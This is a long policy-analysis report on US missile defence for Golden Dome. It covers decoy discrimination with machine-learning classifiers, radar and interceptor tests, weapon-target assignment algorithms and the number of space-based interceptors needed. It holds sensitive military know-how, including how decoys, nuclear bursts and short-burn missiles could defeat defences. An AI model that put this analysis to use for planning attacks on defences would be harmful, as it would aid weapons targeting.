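GMD has 44 interceptors, so at the lower threshold a single missile would use up most of them. Ten such missiles would require about 120 interceptors at the higher threshold, or 40 with perfect discrimination. The chance of flagging all ten warheads at the higher threshold would be 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. A good classifier would therefore help the defender a great deal, but it cannot make up for a shortage of interceptors.

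These averages may not describe a typical attack if the classifier's mistakes are related. If all 20 decoys are copies of the same balloon, the classifier will tend to give them similar scores. A 10% false-alarm rate could then mean no false alarms in nine attacks and 20 in the tenth.

### What the Missile Defense Agency has built and tested

The agency's newest sensor for this work, the Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear Space Force Station in Alaska, uses the S-band, with a wavelength of about 10 cm. The American Physical Society group expects it to observe several missiles at once for long periods, but in less detail than an X-band radar could. The large floating radar in the Pacific uses the X-band, but it has to be in position beforehand, and its field of view is too narrow to follow several ICBMs at once.

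The Alaska radar first tracked a live ICBM-like target on 23 June 2025, in a test called FTX-26a. The agency had originally planned the test for fiscal 2022, according to Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency’s long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025). The agency's own account, Hair's *Long Range Discrimination Radar (LRDR) successfully tracks ballistic missile during test (FTX-26a)* (2025), says that the target was launched from an aircraft over the northern Pacific and flew more than 2,000 km off Alaska's southern coast. The radar sent its data through C2BMC to GMD, which simulated an engagement.

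It is unclear how much the test showed about discrimination. Lockheed Martin, which built the radar, said in *An American Shield* (2025) that the target carried countermeasures and that the radar had discriminated it "in a complex environment". The agency's account mentions neither countermeasures nor discrimination. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), credits the radar with acquiring, tracking and reporting the target. None of the three gives the number of decoys or an error rate, so an outsider cannot replace the 95% and 10% in the example with real figures.

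The Space Force accepted the radar for missile defence on 4 December 2025, and the MDA will keep paying for its development and upgrades, according to the U.S. Space Force's *CFC LRDR operational acceptance* (2025). Collins told Congress that a new software build, delivered a year early, had improved the radar's discrimination against additional threats, and that discrimination had also improved in GMD itself.

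Advanced Object Classification, a separate project, adds software to the five older Upgraded Early Warning Radars. Their wavelength of about 70 cm suits searching a wide area but not picking out detail. CSIS's *Upgraded Early Warning Radar (UEWR)* explains that these radars cannot discriminate in midcourse but can begin to sort objects into threatening and harmless, which leaves fewer for a sharper radar to examine. The Space Force evaluated the software in simulations of the Clear radar in April and May 2025, according to DOT&E. The MDA then tried version 1.0 on the radar itself during FTX-26a.

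Collins did not say whether the software learns from data. But the agency's request for information on version 1.1, which the contract-listing site BidNet Direct reproduces, describes Advanced Object Classification as 37 algorithms that use machine learning "to improve overall classification results". The agency did not specify how many of the 37 learn from data, or whether they learned from real radar returns or simulated ones. It asked companies about their experience with both kinds of data, and with neural networks, decision trees and clustering.

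DefenseScoop's *Missile Defense Agency looking to upgrade algorithms to improve object classification* reports that version 1.1 would also store its classification data in a plain file, which the government could change without rebuilding the software or going back to the developer. The radar's hardware and pulses would stay the same. Better software can extract more information from the same echoes, for instance by tracking how an object's brightness varies over several minutes, but it cannot recover details the radar never measured. In April 2026 Collins said the agency was awarding a contract to expand the software and install it at all five sites.

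The Discriminating Space Sensor would add an infrared view from orbit. Its two prototypes are to follow ballistic missiles from "birth-to-death", and the Space Force will then decide on the design of an operational version. In August 2024, *Missile Defense Agency eyes discriminating space sensor launch by 2029* (Albon, 2024) reported a planned launch in 2029, and that is still the planned date. An earlier project, the Precision Tracking Space System, ended in 2013. The National Academies had judged its satellites too expensive and too far from the missiles to supply useful discrimination data.

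### The missing examples

Every detection rate comes from tests against a particular set of decoys. The American Physical Society group thinks a defender is unlikely to have detailed information beforehand about the decoys an enemy would use. This is a problem for any discrimination software, but it is worse for machine learning, as it was with simulated gliders, because a classifier trained on decoys that American engineers build or simulate learns what those engineers expect North Korea to do.

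Publicly described tests have supplied few good examples. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (2019) found that GMD's intercept tests up to 2018 had not included realistic decoys. According to the American Physical Society group, when testers did use decoys, they made them much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor in advance to use the difference. DOT&E has warned every year since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop threats faster than the United States develops test targets and computer models of them. The office credits GMD only with being able to stop a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures".

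The enemy can also change its decoys after engineers have trained the classifier. If a new coating raised the false-alarm rate in the example from 10% to 60%, the classifier would flag about 13 objects, each with a 7% chance of being the warhead. Operators relying on the old test results would still put the chance at 32%.

Nuclear explosions in space could disrupt radar measurements. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up would create a cloud of ionised gas more than 400 km across, and radars would struggle to track anything behind it. The American Physical Society group cites Pentagon research from 1963 on much smaller and thinner clouds, which caused tracking errors averaging 4 km and made an object's apparent radar size vary by a factor of 10,000. Absorption falls with the square of the radar's frequency, so the Long Range Discrimination Radar would lose roughly a fiftieth as much of its signal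 as the early-warning radars, though fluctuations would still disturb its readings. The radars that run Advanced Object Classification would be affected most.

The study group concluded that, for the next 15 years, the midcourse system could not be expected to reliably stop more than the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles. Lamb and Grego (2026), two of the group's leaders, restated that finding in October in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* and applied it to Golden Dome's first goals. Two MIT physicists argue in Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026) that moving the interceptors into orbit would not help in midcourse, because the decoys would be just as hard to tell from the warhead.

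### How far the defender can catch up

The critics may underestimate how hard it is to make decoys that work. CSIS reports that the main American programme for warheads and countermeasures had cost $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars by 1978. The Navy's first countermeasures for the Polaris missile included chaff (strips that reflect radar) cut for the wrong frequencies and decoys too small for Soviet radars to detect. In a 1961 Soviet test, operators told the inflatable decoys apart from the missile and intercepted it. Attackers also need realistic flight tests to be confident in their decoys, and the United States may be able to observe those tests and collect the data it lacks.

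This history is good evidence against the idea that any country with an ICBM automatically has good decoys. North Korea claimed to have tested a missile with three warheads and a decoy in June 2024, but South Korean video suggests the test probably failed. The argument is weaker when applied to anti-simulation, because the American Physical Society group thinks engineers could adequately test warhead-hiding balloons on the ground, where nobody would see them. An attacker also doesn't need the confidence that American planners wanted, since a modest chance of getting one nuclear warhead through may be enough. CSIS also mentions Patriot's successes in Ukraine against Russian missiles with countermeasures, but those took place inside the atmosphere, where light balloons do not work.

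A second type of sensor would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. Suppose a radar classifier and an infrared classifier each have 95% detection and 10% false alarms, and the system flags only objects that both select. On average it would flag 0.2 decoys instead of two, and a flagged object would be the warhead 82% of the time. The system would also miss the warhead almost 10% of the time, though engineers could reduce this by combining the two scores before applying a threshold. But a metal-coated balloon around the warhead reflects radar waves and blocks the warhead's own infrared light, so both classifiers could easily fail at the same time.

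Watching the objects from the moment of release could expose a difference in mass that is invisible later. If a 1,000 kg final stage pushes off a 500 kg warhead at 1 m/s, the stage recoils at 0.5 m/s. If it pushes off a 1 kg balloon at the same speed, it recoils at only 1 mm/s. The attacker could hide the recoil by firing small thrusters during the release. The defender also needs a sensor within view of the release. The curve of the Earth hides an object 500 km up from any ground radar more than about 2,500 km away, and Clear is over 5,000 km from North Korea. American radars in Japan are much closer, but they are within reach of North Korea's shorter-range missiles. The need to see the release is the best argument for the Discriminating Space Sensor, provided enough of its satellites are close enough to watch it.

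Defenders may also be able to adapt faster than attackers. CSIS notes that designing and checking a decoy can take years, while an update to discrimination software might take much less time and remain secret. The editable file in Advanced Object Classification 1.1 would allow such updates. Fast updates have already been useful against conventional missiles. Collins said the MDA had sent Aegis ships 15 rapid software updates that drew on combat in the Red Sea and the defence of Israel. In those conflicts, the defenders could learn from one attack before the next. But a nuclear attack may give them their first and only look at the enemy's decoys, and being able to change the file quickly is of little use if they don't know what to put in it.

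DOT&E recommends preparing for unfamiliar decoys with "parametric" targets and threat models, whose features testers can vary quickly and methodically. Testers would still not have the enemy's actual decoy, but they could measure how fast a classifier's error rate rises as decoys become less like the ones it was trained on.

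## Deciding which interceptor engages which missile

Once the defence has tracks and a list of probable warheads, it has to divide its interceptors among those warheads. Researchers have studied this task, called weapon-target assignment, since the 1950s. Its basic form requires only a formula and a way to search for the best answer, not AI.

### The formula

Each incoming missile j has a value Vⱼ, which represents the damage it would do. Each pairing of an interceptor i with a missile j has a probability pᵢⱼ of a hit. The variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor i goes to missile j and 0 if it doesn't, and each interceptor can go to only one missile. The software looks for the assignment that gives the lowest

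expected surviving value = Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The Π term multiplies the miss probabilities of all the interceptors sent at one missile, giving the chance that they all miss. The Σ term adds up the expected damage from every missile.

Suppose two equally dangerous missiles are coming and the defender has four interceptors that each hit 70% of the time. The chance of stopping both is:

two each: (1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.3²) = 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.83

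three and one: (1 − 0.3³) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.973 × 0.7 = 0.68

A third interceptor achieves little because its target has only a 9% chance of surviving the first two. Hong (2026) proved in *On the problem of assigning multiple interceptors over multiple aerial threats* that spreading interceptors evenly across the missiles lets the fewest through on average when the defender fires all its interceptors in a single salvo and both the interceptors and the missiles are identical.

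In the example, firing three interceptors at the first missile and one at the second becomes the better choice once stopping the first is worth more than about 3.3 times as much as stopping the second. No algorithm can work out from radar data how much more a city is worth than an airfield, so people have to set the values beforehand.

They also have to choose the goal. Suppose there are two interceptors and two equally valuable missiles, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting one missile but only a 10% chance of hitting the other. Firing both at the easy missile lets 1.09 missiles through on average, compared with 1.2 for firing one at each, so the better choice under the formula is to ignore the hard one. But that leaves no chance of stopping both missiles, while firing one at each gives a 7% chance. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats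 the chance of stopping every missile by a deadline as a separate objective, suited to cases where a single missile getting through would be a catastrophe.

The basic formula also includes no penalty for using an interceptor, so the software does not hold any back. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, found that their program used its whole stock whenever a target remained, and they suggest adding a penalty for each shot. If a missile would do 100 units of damage, successive interceptors prevent 70, 21, 6.3 and 1.9 units on average. With a penalty of 5 units per interceptor, the software would stop after three.

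### Firing, looking and firing again

A defender with enough time can fire one interceptor, check whether it hit and fire a second only if it missed. The chance of stopping the missile is still 91%, but the average number of interceptors falls from 2 to:

1 + 0.3 = 1.3

The same method makes a fixed stock more effective. With two missiles and four interceptors, the defender could fire one at each missile and then divide the other two among any survivors, which raises the chance of stopping both from 83% to 92%. The average of 1.3 interceptors per missile is not a safe basis for deciding how many to buy, though. Ten missiles would take 13 on average, but there is a 35% chance that more than three of the first ten shots miss, in which case 13 would not be enough.

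Saving interceptors this way takes time. Suppose an interceptor takes 200 seconds to reach a warhead and a radar takes another 30 to assess the result. A second interceptor with the same flight time would arrive 430 seconds after the first launch, and at 6 km per second the warhead would have travelled about 2,600 km by then. An ICBM's midcourse phase is long enough for that if the sensors find the warhead early, but its last minute in the atmosphere is too short. Wrong assessments also reduce the chance of stopping the missile, from 91% to 87% if the radar misclassifies one miss in five as a hit.

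Pytlak and colleagues simulated 400 interceptors against 400 targets. Firing in three rounds and checking the results between them roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets, compared with firing a single salvo. About 40 targets survived either way, but those that survived the three rounds were less valuable. With 20 interceptors against 80 targets, the checks made almost no difference because every interceptor already had a fresh target to shoot at. The simulation assumed that no new missiles appeared and that the defender always knew which targets it had destroyed.

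Chen and colleagues found that if all the surviving missiles are equally hard to hit, the best policy is still to spread interceptors evenly over them in each round. When one of two missiles is harder to hit, the best first round concentrates more on it the further away the deadline is, presumably because the easier one can be engaged later.

### Searching for the best assignment

Four interceptors and two missiles allow 2⁴ = 16 possible assignments, but 20 interceptors and ten missiles allow 10²⁰, which a computer checking a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years to go through. The problem would be easy if each missile could receive only one interceptor. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (Autenrieb and Ostermann, 2025) describes the Hungarian algorithm, a method from the 1950s that finds the best one-to-one pairing in a number of steps that grows with the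 cube of the problem's size. But when several interceptors can go to the same missile, the benefit of sending each one depends on which others are sent there. This version of the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case without the computing time growing faster than any fixed power of the problem's size.

That applies to the worst case, and exact methods have become much faster on the cases researchers test. In 2007, *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* reported exact solutions for up to 80 weapons and 80 targets. Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, handled 10,000 of each on a laptop.

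The method works with patterns, such as "interceptors 3 and 17 go to missile 5". The program starts with a small set of patterns and finds the best combination, at first allowing fractions of a pattern. It then calculates a value for each interceptor, based on how much damage it could prevent elsewhere. Next it searches for new patterns that prevent more damage than the combined value of their interceptors, adds them and solves again. When it can find no more, it splits the problem into branches to remove any remaining fractions. It never has to list most of the possible assignments.

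Pytlak and colleagues ran a version of this method on an ordinary desktop processor:

| Targets | Interceptors | Time to solve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0.15 seconds |
| 400 | 400 | 0.5 seconds |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 22 seconds |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 19 minutes |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |

The time needed to find an exact answer can still grow suddenly, as it did from 22 seconds to 19 minutes when interceptors outnumbered targets. But for GMD's 44 interceptors and a raid of a few hundred missiles, it takes less than a second.

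A heuristic is faster and simpler but does not guarantee the best answer. The usual heuristic for this problem is greedy: it picks the pairing that prevents the most damage, then the next best, until the interceptors run out. Greedy rules often do well, but they can go badly wrong. Suppose interceptor A has an 80% chance of hitting missile 1 and a 70% chance of hitting missile 2, while interceptor B has a 70% chance of hitting missile 1 and only a 10% chance of hitting missile 2. The greedy rule assigns A to missile 1. It then assigns B to missile 1 as well, because a second shot there prevents slightly more damage on average than a first shot at missile 2. Nothing is fired at missile 2, and an average of 1.06 missiles survive. Assigning A to missile 2 and B to missile 1 would have reduced that average to 0.6.

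In reinforcement learning, a program fights many simulated battles and learns to favour choices that lead to less damage. Training is slow, but the trained program produces assignments quickly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro, 2023) reported near-optimal results 1,000 times faster than an exact solver. However, the paper studied attack rather than defence, and its comparison predates the fast exact methods. Pytlak and colleagues cite earlier learning methods that needed several hours for problems of up to 60 weapons and 60 targets.

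The better argument for machine learning is that a trained program could learn to hold interceptors back for a second wave, while an exact solver finds the best answer for the missiles now on the list. *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) reported lower average damage from a learned policy in a detailed simulation of drone attacks. As with decoys, though, an enemy may not attack in the way the designers simulated.

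Autenrieb and Ostermann, at the German Aerospace Center, used a language model to assign interceptors to targets. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, the distances, closing speeds and priorities for ten interceptors and ten targets, and asked it to pair them. All ten interceptions succeeded in simulation, and the model performed about as well as classical methods. Each query took one to two seconds, none of the targets manoeuvred, and a conventional solver was available as a backup in case the model returned an unusable answer. The researchers see an advantage in not having to set numerical weights for distance, speed and priority. But the model must still trade these off, and a commander can inspect a written weight more easily than a language model's judgement.

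The published results therefore give little reason to use machine learning just to solve the assignment formula faster. Estimating the formula's inputs accurately is harder. A hit probability depends on the track, the interceptor's reach and whether the target is a warhead, and the exact solver will optimise using whatever estimates it receives, even if they are wrong. Machine learning from test and combat data could improve those estimates.

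### The networks that connect the batteries

Even a perfect solver requires data on every missile and the ability to direct every battery. The MDA's C2BMC network provides part of this today.

In an "engage on remote" shot, the kind planned for Project Maverick, a battery's fire-control computer calculates an intercept point from another sensor's track and launches the interceptor. The network keeps sending updates until the interceptor's own sensor finds the target. In the simpler "launch on remote", the battery's radar takes over after launch. If a missile is travelling at 3 km per second and remote data let a battery engage it 600 km earlier in its flight, the battery gains 200 seconds, which might be enough for a second shot.

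Batteries that share tracks still need to coordinate their fire. Suppose two batteries with two interceptors each face two missiles. If each battery fires both interceptors at a missile it picks at random, they will pick the same one half the time. Their chance of stopping both missiles is 41%, compared with 83% if each battery targets a different missile. Today much of the planning happens inside separate weapon systems. According to Collins, GMD has a dedicated ground system that plans the engagement, assigns tasks to the interceptors at launch and sends them updates in flight.

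The MDA's Joint Track Management Capability (JTMC) Bridge is meant to connect the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force networks that control weapons. It should enter service in 2027–2028 alongside three existing programmes, including the Army's Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). IBCS replaces the separate control stations of systems such as Patriot with a common one, so that a launcher can use data from any connected Army radar. Collins listed "force level engagement coordination" among the capabilities still under development for the bridge. This would address the problem of the two batteries.

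*Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) warns that a central computer that makes all the assignments is a bottleneck and a single point of failure. In the paper's alternative, each unit calculates how much damage its own weapons would prevent, bids for targets and settles conflicts by exchanging messages with its neighbours. In simulations, this method produced better assignments with less communication than two earlier decentralised methods. But it still requires the units to agree on which targets exist, which can be the hardest part in missile defence.

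### AI-enabled fire control and the Golden Dome software

Officials did not define the "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept" shown on their August 2025 slides. Dan Wald, who directs AI work at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, offered one interpretation at a separate event in Huntsville that week. He described software that recommends intercepts and ways to use resources, and said it could reduce the number of people needed from a dozen to two, Defense One reported.

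The Army had given a fuller account five months earlier. Major General Frank Lozano, who ran its missile and space programmes, told Defense News that the Army wanted "more AI-enabled fire control" for Golden Dome, partly to reduce the number of soldiers needed. It would first list what the operators at every IBCS terminal do, then identify the data behind each action, write a "decision rubric" for turning the data into a decision, and code algorithms to apply the rubric. The software would have to return the decision to a person at certain trigger points.

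That sounds more like automating a written procedure than letting a machine learn its own, although parts of it could use machine learning. The Army had also begun talks with Anduril, a defence technology company that had just bought the developer of the fire-control software for IBCS.

Golden Dome's own command-and-control software is a separate project. In July 2025, two days into the job, Guetlein promised to demonstrate it every six months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*. The magazine compared it to an older Pentagon effort to connect sensors and weapons across the services, still unfinished after years of work. A consortium of nine companies is guiding the new network's development. American forces overseas may also use it if it succeeds, according to Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden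 Dome Command And Control*.

In August 2026, the programme revealed its first two large tests, one of which took place in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Golden Dome's vice director, said the purpose was to validate software and connections between sensors and weapons that differ from today's, over the longest distances the programme's testers had ever tried, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Companies could watch whether or not they had a contract. Gibson promised "bigger and more complex" tests over the following year, if Congress provides the money.

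Guetlein called the results very promising, but the officials did not say how many targets the tests involved, whether anything hit them or whether software chose which weapon engaged which target. A test with one target and one weapon could validate a new data link without requiring that choice.

### The Next Generation Interceptor

Part of the assignment will eventually take place in space, because each Next Generation Interceptor (NGI) will carry several kill vehicles instead of the one on current GMD interceptors.

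The earlier example with 20 decoys required about 12 interceptors. If each NGI carried four kill vehicles, a number chosen only for illustration, three NGIs could do the same job.

After release, the same assignment problem would recur on a smaller scale, with a few kill vehicles to divide among a cloud of objects. Estimates of which objects are warheads would change as the vehicles' sensors got closer. Fuel limits which objects each vehicle can reach. A kill vehicle that can change its sideways speed by 500 m/s could reach an object up to 50 km off its path if it committed 100 seconds before impact, but only 5 km off with ten seconds left. Waiting therefore provides better information but leaves fewer objects within reach, and a person on the ground would have too little time to weigh this for each vehicle.

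Kill vehicles on the same rocket are also all lost if it fails, which breaks the formula's assumption that misses are independent. Suppose a rocket works 95% of the time and each kill vehicle it delivers hits 70% of the time. Four kill vehicles from four separate rockets would have a 98.7% chance of stopping a warhead, compared with 94.2% for four from one rocket. Good planning software would therefore send kill vehicles from different rockets at the same object, so the NGIs would have to coordinate their plans.

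None of this has flown yet. Lockheed Martin is the main contractor. Collins expected a full design review in late 2026. An experimental flight with two of the new kill vehicles should follow in 2028, the first two tests of the complete interceptor in 2029, and delivery in 2030. Collins blamed the programme's earlier delay mainly on difficulty producing the solid-fuel motors, not on the software.

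### The dispute over the missing rules

In *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) support Golden Dome but argue that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors without awarding a contract for the rule that connects them, a model for rehearsing it or a test to prove it. Critics of the programme usually doubt instead that its interceptors will work.

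A laser can fire at only one target at a time and must hold its beam there for several seconds. Its specification lists the targets it can destroy, but separate software has to decide which to destroy first. In the Red Sea, American warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost about a hundred times as much as the drones. Every engagement succeeded, but the exchange was a losing one financially, much like the result of a formula that assigns interceptors to targets without counting the cost of each shot.

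Gopalaswamy and Dant want the government to specify the decision software as a separate component with open interfaces, and to put a neutral company in charge of integration. They write from an industry point of view, and their proposal would bring work to integration contractors, which is a reason to examine it but not to dismiss it.

Before their article appeared, the programme had said that command and control was its first priority, that nine companies were working on the network, and that the summer tests had exercised the links between sensors and weapons. This is good evidence that the Pentagon has not neglected the software, but it answers the complaint about rules less well. A battery can receive a perfect track over a link and still need rules for whether to fire, which missile to engage, and how many interceptors to save for the next wave.

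The rules may exist in secret. The Pentagon has good reason to hide the details, since an enemy who knew the values in the formula could aim at whatever the software ranks lowest. But it could say publicly that it requires such rules, who is responsible for them and how often crews rehearse with them, without revealing the values.

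## Space-based interceptors and the time available to decide

The assignment problem is the same in orbit as on the ground, but there is much less time to solve it. The Pentagon wants space-based interceptors mainly for the boost phase, so sensors must find the missile, a person or a program must decide to fire, and the interceptor must arrive, all before the missile's engines burn out.

### The case for hitting a missile early

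A boosting missile has a plume that is easy to see and usually still carries its warheads and decoys, so one hit can stop them all. Lockheed Martin, which is competing to build the interceptors, calls this moment "the clearest shot for the defense" in *Extending the Shield Upward*. The American Physical Society study group doubts that the interceptors would work, but it also acknowledges that one effective boost-phase system could in principle defend a very large area.

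The bright plume complicates the final approach, because the kill vehicle has to pick out the much dimmer rocket body beside it and hit that body while the missile is accelerating and travelling at about 6 km per second. The study group notes that nobody has yet demonstrated this step.

A collision may also stop the engine without destroying the warhead, which then falls short of its target. If North Korea had aimed the missile at the United States, the warhead could land in China, Russia, Canada or a nearer American city. The interceptor therefore has to arrive some seconds before the engine would have shut down, while the missile is still too slow to reach the United States.

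Interceptors on ships, drones or aircraft would be cheaper than satellites, but they would have to wait outside the range of North Korea's defences and then chase the missile from behind. The group found that even a 5 km/s interceptor launched from anywhere outside China and Russia could not reach a solid-fuel Hwasong-18 in time if the missile were fired towards Boston from north-central North Korea, even with no time allowed for a decision. An interceptor based in a strip of sea off North Korea's east coast might reach the slower-burning Hwasong-15 in time. A laser would need no flight time, but it would have to produce about 3 megawatts and hold its beam on the missile for 5 to 20 seconds, and the group does not expect such a weapon within 15 years. Satellites avoid the problem of distance because they can pass directly over the launch site.

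### A budget of 180 seconds

Take a solid-fuel ICBM that burns for 180 seconds, about as long as Russia's Topol. The defence spends 45 seconds detecting and tracking it and 15 seconds deciding to fire. If the interceptor averages 5 km per second, then:

flight time = 180 − 45 − 15 = 120 seconds

reach = 120 × 5 = 600 km

The American Physical Society group's figure of 45 seconds is for solid-fuel missiles. Clouds may hide the missile for the first 30 seconds, and software needs about 15 more to work out where it is heading. The same steps take 65 seconds for a liquid-fuel missile because it climbs more slowly.

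Thirty more seconds of deliberation would leave 90 seconds of flight and a reach of 450 km. The area within reach depends on the square of the distance, so the number of satellites needed would rise by a factor of:

(600 ÷ 450)² = 1.78

This calculation simplifies a real engagement in several ways, all of which favour the defender. It lets the interceptor strike at the last moment of the burn, although a live warhead could by then reach American soil. If the deadline were 10 seconds earlier, the original reach would fall from 600 km to 550 km. The calculation also ignores the satellite's height. If the satellite orbits 200 km above the point of interception, the interceptor uses part of its reach to descend, and a 30-second delay then requires 1.97 times as many satellites, rather than 1.78 times. The interceptor also needs time to accelerate, so its average speed would be lower over a shorter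 flight.

The same calculation gives a rough limit on what AI could contribute. Software that decided instantly would extend the reach to 675 km and cut the number of satellites by 21%. If it also established the track the moment the missile left the clouds, the reach would be 750 km and the reduction 36%. Software cannot track a missile before the sensors can detect it. The American Physical Society group accepts that machine learning and better sensors might gain time, but calls the improvement "as-yet-unquantified".

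An attacker can change the time available by much more. A missile that burned for only 100 seconds would leave the interceptor 40 seconds of flight and a reach of 200 km, so the defender would need nine times as many satellites. The missile would also leave the clouds sooner, which would restore some of that time. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, a study for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) cite the physicist Richard Garwin's 1990 argument that the Soviet Union could build such a missile by giving up some payload. They treat it as hypothetical and doubt that North Korea could build one now.

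### Why most of the satellites are out of range

An interceptor in geostationary orbit would stay above one spot, but it would be much too far away to reach a missile in two minutes. In low orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, a satellite orbits the Earth in about an hour and a half. It crosses a circular area with a radius of 600 km in less than three minutes, and on most passes around the Earth it misses that area.

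If the interceptors are spread evenly between 45° north and 45° south, they cover about 361 million km². The circle within reach of a missile covers 1.13 million km², so the number in orbit for each one within range is:

361 ÷ 1.13 = about 320

If each interceptor has a reach of 450 km, about 570 satellites are needed to keep an average of one interceptor within range. Analysts call this number the absentee ratio. An average of one does not guarantee that an interceptor is within range at every moment. If the satellites were scattered at random, none would be in range 37% of the time. Careful spacing closes many of the gaps, but a dependable system still needs more satellites than the absentee ratio.

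The number of satellites needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles launched together. Ten missiles from one area require ten interceptors within reach of that area, and because the satellites keep moving, the whole constellation has to be ten times as dense. At 320 satellites per missile, that is 3,200 satellites. The American Physical Society group calculates that new interceptors would replace the used ones after about 200 seconds, so the attacker only has to launch all the missiles within that time.

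An attacker could also exploit the gap left by used interceptors. Stein and colleagues describe an attacker who fires missiles from silos first, then fires mobile missiles from a place further along the satellites' path, where the depleted part of the constellation would soon arrive. They note that well-planned orbits could counter this. Cheap unarmed rockets might also draw interceptors away, especially if the system fired on little evidence to save time.

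### Estimates of the number needed

The American Physical Society group worked out how many interceptors would keep at least one within range of every missile in a North Korean attack:

| Attack | Interceptors with no decision time | Interceptors with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|
| One Hwasong-15 (liquid fuel) | 400 | 500 |
| Four Hwasong-15s | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| Ten Hwasong-15s | 4,000 | 5,500 |
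| One Hwasong-18 (solid fuel) | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| Ten Hwasong-18s | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Taking thirty seconds to decide increases the size of the constellation needed by about 38% for ten liquid-fuel missiles and by 125% for ten solid-fuel ones, because the delay takes up a larger share of the solid-fuel missiles' shorter flight. The 125% is higher than the 78% in the simple example partly because the group's interceptors have to accelerate to their top speed of 4 km/s.

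Most of the group's other assumptions help the defender. It assumes that every interceptor works, the enemy uses no countermeasures, and the system does not try to protect Alaska or cities in the northern United States. One assumption may make the numbers too high, because satellites bunch up near the northern and southern limits of their orbits, and placing those limits near North Korea's latitude might halve the constellation. The group expects a smaller reduction in practice, since missiles aimed at different cities would have to be hit at different latitudes.

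The group used the method of an earlier American Physical Society study. Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) reported that the earlier study found boost-phase defence virtually impossible in all but a few limited circumstances. That study considered a single missile, and North Korea had not yet built a solid-fuel ICBM at the time. Technology has since made interceptors lighter and launches much cheaper, but neither change gives an interceptor more time.

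Stein and colleagues used a simpler model, in which the interceptor reaches its top speed instantly. They found that defending against four North Korean missiles with a 100-second burn would take more than 5,000 interceptors, if the interceptors flew at 4 km/s and launched 30 seconds after the missiles. For China's silo fields, assuming a 190-second burn, the number ranged from several thousand under the most favourable assumptions to tens of thousands under less favourable ones. These figures allow for one interceptor per missile, so firing a second at each would double them.

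Stein and colleagues call the time before firing the "release time" and tested values of 15, 30 and 45 seconds, all shorter than the 60 seconds in the example above. The 15-second case requires a breakthrough in sensing and a highly automated command system, and leaves "functionally no decision time". Their modelling suggests that the Congressional Budget Office assumed a release time close to 15 seconds. The office put the cost of a network of space-based interceptors at up to $542 billion over 20 years, according to Fortune (2026). If Stein and colleagues are right, a network that gave a person time to decide would need more satellites than the office counted.

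A constellation of thousands of satellites is no longer implausible, since SpaceX's Starlink internet network has more than 10,000. But satellites in such low orbits last only about five years, so the owner of 16,000 interceptors would have to replace about 3,200 a year. Interceptors must also carry a lot of fuel. A faster interceptor has a longer reach but needs a much heavier booster. In the model by Stein and colleagues, the 8 km/s interceptors needed the smallest constellation but still cost the most.

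According to the Arms Control Association, Guetlein has repeatedly responded that outside estimates do not reflect the design his office has chosen. His objection has some merit, because the estimates depend heavily on which attack the system is supposed to stop. A constellation built to stop one North Korean missile could be a tenth the size of one built to stop ten. The interceptors are also meant to work in the midcourse and glide phases, so a satellite that is too far away during the boost phase might still be able to attempt an interception later, though in midcourse it would face the decoys.

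The secret design is still subject to the same geometry. If the interceptors had 50% more reach than the American Physical Society group assumed, the constellation could shrink by a factor of 2.25. If better-placed orbits then halved it, stopping ten Hwasong-18s would still require about 3,600 interceptors, even with no time allowed for deciding whether to fire. The Pentagon could answer its critics by disclosing the release time and the size of the attack it has in mind, but it has refused even to brief the Congressional Budget Office.

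Supporters agree that time would be short. Gopalaswamy and Dant write that a large attack would leave "no time for a human decision on each shot". People would have to set the rules for firing before the attack began.

### Brilliant Pebbles

Brilliant Pebbles, part of Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, was an earlier US plan for small interceptors in orbit, with 4,600 in the first phase. Each would sit inside a protective satellite, called a "life jacket", that carried its own sensor, so it would not need other satellites to detect a launch and direct it to the target. This early proposal for autonomy in orbit would have saved the time spent passing data between satellites.

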